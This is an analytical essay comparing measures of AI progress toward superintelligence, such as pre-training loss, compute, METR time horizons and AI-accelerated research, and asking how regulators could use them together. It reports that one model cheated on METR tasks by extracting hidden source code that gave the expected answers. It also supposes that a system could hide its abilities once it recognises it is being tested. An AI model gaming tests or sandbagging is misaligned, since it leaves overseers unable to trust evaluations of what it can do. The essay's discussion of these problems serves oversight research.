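Pachocki can imagine AI producing a burst of improvements to pre-training as early as 2027, similar to its sudden results in mathematics. The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026. He attributes most of that fall to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If AI found much better methods that ran on existing chips, the loss of new models would fall while the number of chips stayed the same.

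### What loss leaves out

Loss measures only pre-training. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason, and someone watching only loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity.

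Developers could get around an agreed limit on pre-training loss by stopping pre-training just above it and using the remaining compute for reinforcement learning, or by letting the model reason for longer when it runs.

Different companies' figures are hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. A longer token is usually harder to predict, so it adds more to the average loss. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that companies might need to report bits per byte of text instead:

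bits per byte = log-perplexity / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Suppose two companies' models predict text equally well, at 0.29 bits per byte, but the first company's tokens average 4 bytes and the second's average 3. The first company would report a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats per token and the second 0.60. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the second company.

Microsoft could avoid this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. Suleyman, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers that close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

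The test data is OpenAI's own code. According to the Hindustan Times, it is a fixed sample that OpenAI keeps out of training. Rivals can't easily train on it, but outsiders also need OpenAI's help to repeat the measurement. A model could also get better at predicting one company's code without getting much better at anything else.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for that. Microsoft's result is mildly reassuring, because another company's model has probably seen much less of OpenAI's code in training.

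The unknown floor, E, is a further problem. Suppose the part of the loss above E shrinks as C^−0.15, as in the worked example for scaling laws. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 with the same methods would then multiply the compute needed by

((0.76 − E) / (0.69 − E))^(1/0.15)

This number is 3 if the floor is 0.3, 8 if it is 0.5, and 46 if it is 0.6. So an outsider who knew OpenAI's loss and compute still couldn't tell whether the next window was one slightly larger training run away or several generations of hardware away.

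### Can anyone say which loss is dangerous?

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, welcomed the proposal. She considers perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. Yudkowsky replied to OpenAI's chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki says much the same about his own thresholds, and sees this unpredictability as a reason to agree on limits before models reach new values. But it also means nobody can justify a particular limit by pointing to the ability it would prevent.

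Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several metrics, but he questions whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Nearly everything about OpenAI's models improves over time, so loss would correlate with ability even if other changes caused much of the improvement. The LessWrong discussion *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* contains an older version of this objection, quoting the argument that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard set of text.

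A fair test would be to give base models with different losses the same reasoning training and compare what they can do. If the models with lower loss also did better on hard mathematics, Pachocki's case would be much stronger. OpenAI could run this experiment, but the values it has published aren't enough to answer the question.

Other companies' figures would also help. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its losses, even if nobody can compare them with OpenAI's, because the trend across one company's models would still be informative. He notes that Anthropic might not be able to do so before 14 December, because American rules restrict what companies can disclose after selling shares to the public.

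### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is a more direct measure of ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

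When METR introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that, according to METR's November 2026 update, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

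A METR researcher's note on the measure's limitations (2026) explains that a horizon of one week refers to the human labour a model can replace, with a 50% success rate, not to how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The measure becomes unreliable when models get too good for the tasks, because METR can't estimate h without some tasks that the model fails. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The next version, Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI reports that the interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the doubling rate Faisal reports, the top of that range is more than a year of progress above the bottom.

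The choice of tasks also affects results. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of these tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies train their models for anyway.

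Models can also cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks so that the measure can track more capable models, but models do much worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful.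 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. Naam says that records from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons and that the gap is growing.

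OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of this evidence. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the ranges, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
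| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. But the levels are far apart, since a 40-hour work week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam, though two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures are well outside the range OpenAI measured. Readers could use either source to judge whether AI is improving quickly, but should probably give more weight to OpenAI's records when judging what it can reliably do.

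### How much does AI speed up AI research?

One way to measure automated research is by the share of the work that AI does, but that share doesn't directly show how fast research is going. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run

1 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33

times as fast. AI could speed up research more than this by also helping with the work that people lead, or less if supervising it takes a lot of time.

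METR tried to measure the overall effect, with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal research data, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI could be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

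METR's access mattered because companies use models internally that they haven't released. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The result also surprised experienced forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

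Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It describes the kinds of evidence that were removed and says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. An outside assessment like this is better than a company rating itself, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

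OpenAI relies on its own measurements. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so their average success rate depends on which tasks researchers give them. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show how useful researchers think the agents are, which could differ from how much the agents speed up their work.

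OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, agree that outsiders need this information but would rely on companies to share most of it voluntarily. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their co-authors would limit legal duties to such things as risk management, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The case for a legal duty seems stronger here, because the companies with the most alarming figures have the most reason to keep them private.

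### Comparing the measures

The table applies the five tests of an indicator to each measure. An extra last row shows whether anyone knows in advance what level of the measure would mean superintelligence.

| | Training compute | Log-perplexity | Time horizon | Share or speed of automated research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early? | Yes, large sites are visible a year or two ahead | Partly, developers can predict it before a run | No, needs a working model | Partly, can rise before better models appear |
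| Measurable? | Roughly from outside, precisely by the developer | Precisely, but outsiders need access | Yes with access, but with wide intervals | Poorly, mostly from companies' own ratings |
| Tied to ability? | Loosely | More closely, but misses reasoning | Directly, for tasks with checkable answers | Indirectly, through the pace of progress |
| Stable over time? | No, better algorithms change its meaning | Fairly, if the test data and tokeniser stay the same | No, models outgrow the tasks | No, definitions and ways of working change |
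| Hard to evade? | Partly, better methods need fewer FLOP | No, developers can shift work to later training | Partly, companies can train for similar tasks | No, a company can classify its work differently |
| Known level for superintelligence? | No, estimates differ by many orders of magnitude | No | No | No, even full automation wouldn't settle it |

Compute is the earliest measure, and time horizons are the most directly connected to ability. Loss is a reasonable compromise if companies can agree on a test and don't move too much of their training past it. Research automation is the hardest to measure, but it is a reason to revise forecasts based on the others, since AI that speeds up research could make progress outpace hardware growth.

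No measure does well in the last row. Time horizons come closest to having a natural scale, and some people define superintelligence as the ability to complete a task that would take a person 100 years. Reaching that level from a 40-hour horizon would take about 12 doublings, or just under four years at METR's latest rate. Reaching it from 2.2 hours, at one doubling every five months, would take nearly seven years. These estimates assume a constant growth rate, and nobody can time people on a task longer than a career. A system could also reach a 100-year horizon in software while lacking judgement in other areas.

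Even a perfect test score wouldn't settle whether superintelligence is near. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, when it used special software from OpenAI, and 62.7% with the standard setup. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmark's organisers don't regard even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, and people may not be able to write or mark tests for it.

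### Using several measures together

Compute and loss are more useful together than separately, because the two figures show how much a developer's methods have improved. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a planned run should reach a loss of 0.80 with last year's methods, but it reaches 0.76. The old methods would have needed

((0.80 − 0.5) / (0.76 − 0.5))^(1/0.15) ≈ 2.6

times as much compute to do that. A regulator could then lower a compute threshold by a factor of 2.6 without waiting for a rival to copy the methods. The answer depends on the estimate of the floor, and the developer would have to disclose both figures. OpenAI's disclosure covers only loss.

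Regulators could also use the measures in the order they become available. They would learn from a new data centre which developer to watch and how large its next training run could be. During the run, they would compare the loss with the developer's prediction. Before the developer used the model, even internally, regulators would test its abilities, and afterwards they would check whether it was speeding up research. An unexpected result at any stage would be a reason to look more closely at the next stage.

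Whether this catches more dangerous models depends on how the regulator combines the results. Take 200 new models, two of them dangerous, and suppose an ability test identifies 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Testing all 200 produces about 20 false alarms. Now suppose the regulator tests only the 20 models with the most compute, and each dangerous model has a 90% chance of being among them. False alarms fall to about two, but the chance of catching each dangerous model also falls, to

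0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

(All these rates are invented.) Using compute as a first filter therefore saves a lot of testing but can't find a dangerous model that the test would have missed. To catch more dangerous models, the regulator would have to investigate whenever either measure gave a warning. For example, if unexpectedly low loss identified half of the dangerous models and its mistakes were unrelated to the test's, the two together would catch 95%. This approach would also produce more false alarms.

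However, these measures might well fail for related reasons. The learning method that Byrnes expects would need little compute and might not work by predicting text, so neither FLOP nor loss would give much warning. Ability tests would then matter most, but a system that recognised that it was being tested might hide what it could do. In that case, the earliest evidence would probably come from the system's real work inside the company developing it, which outsiders can't see.
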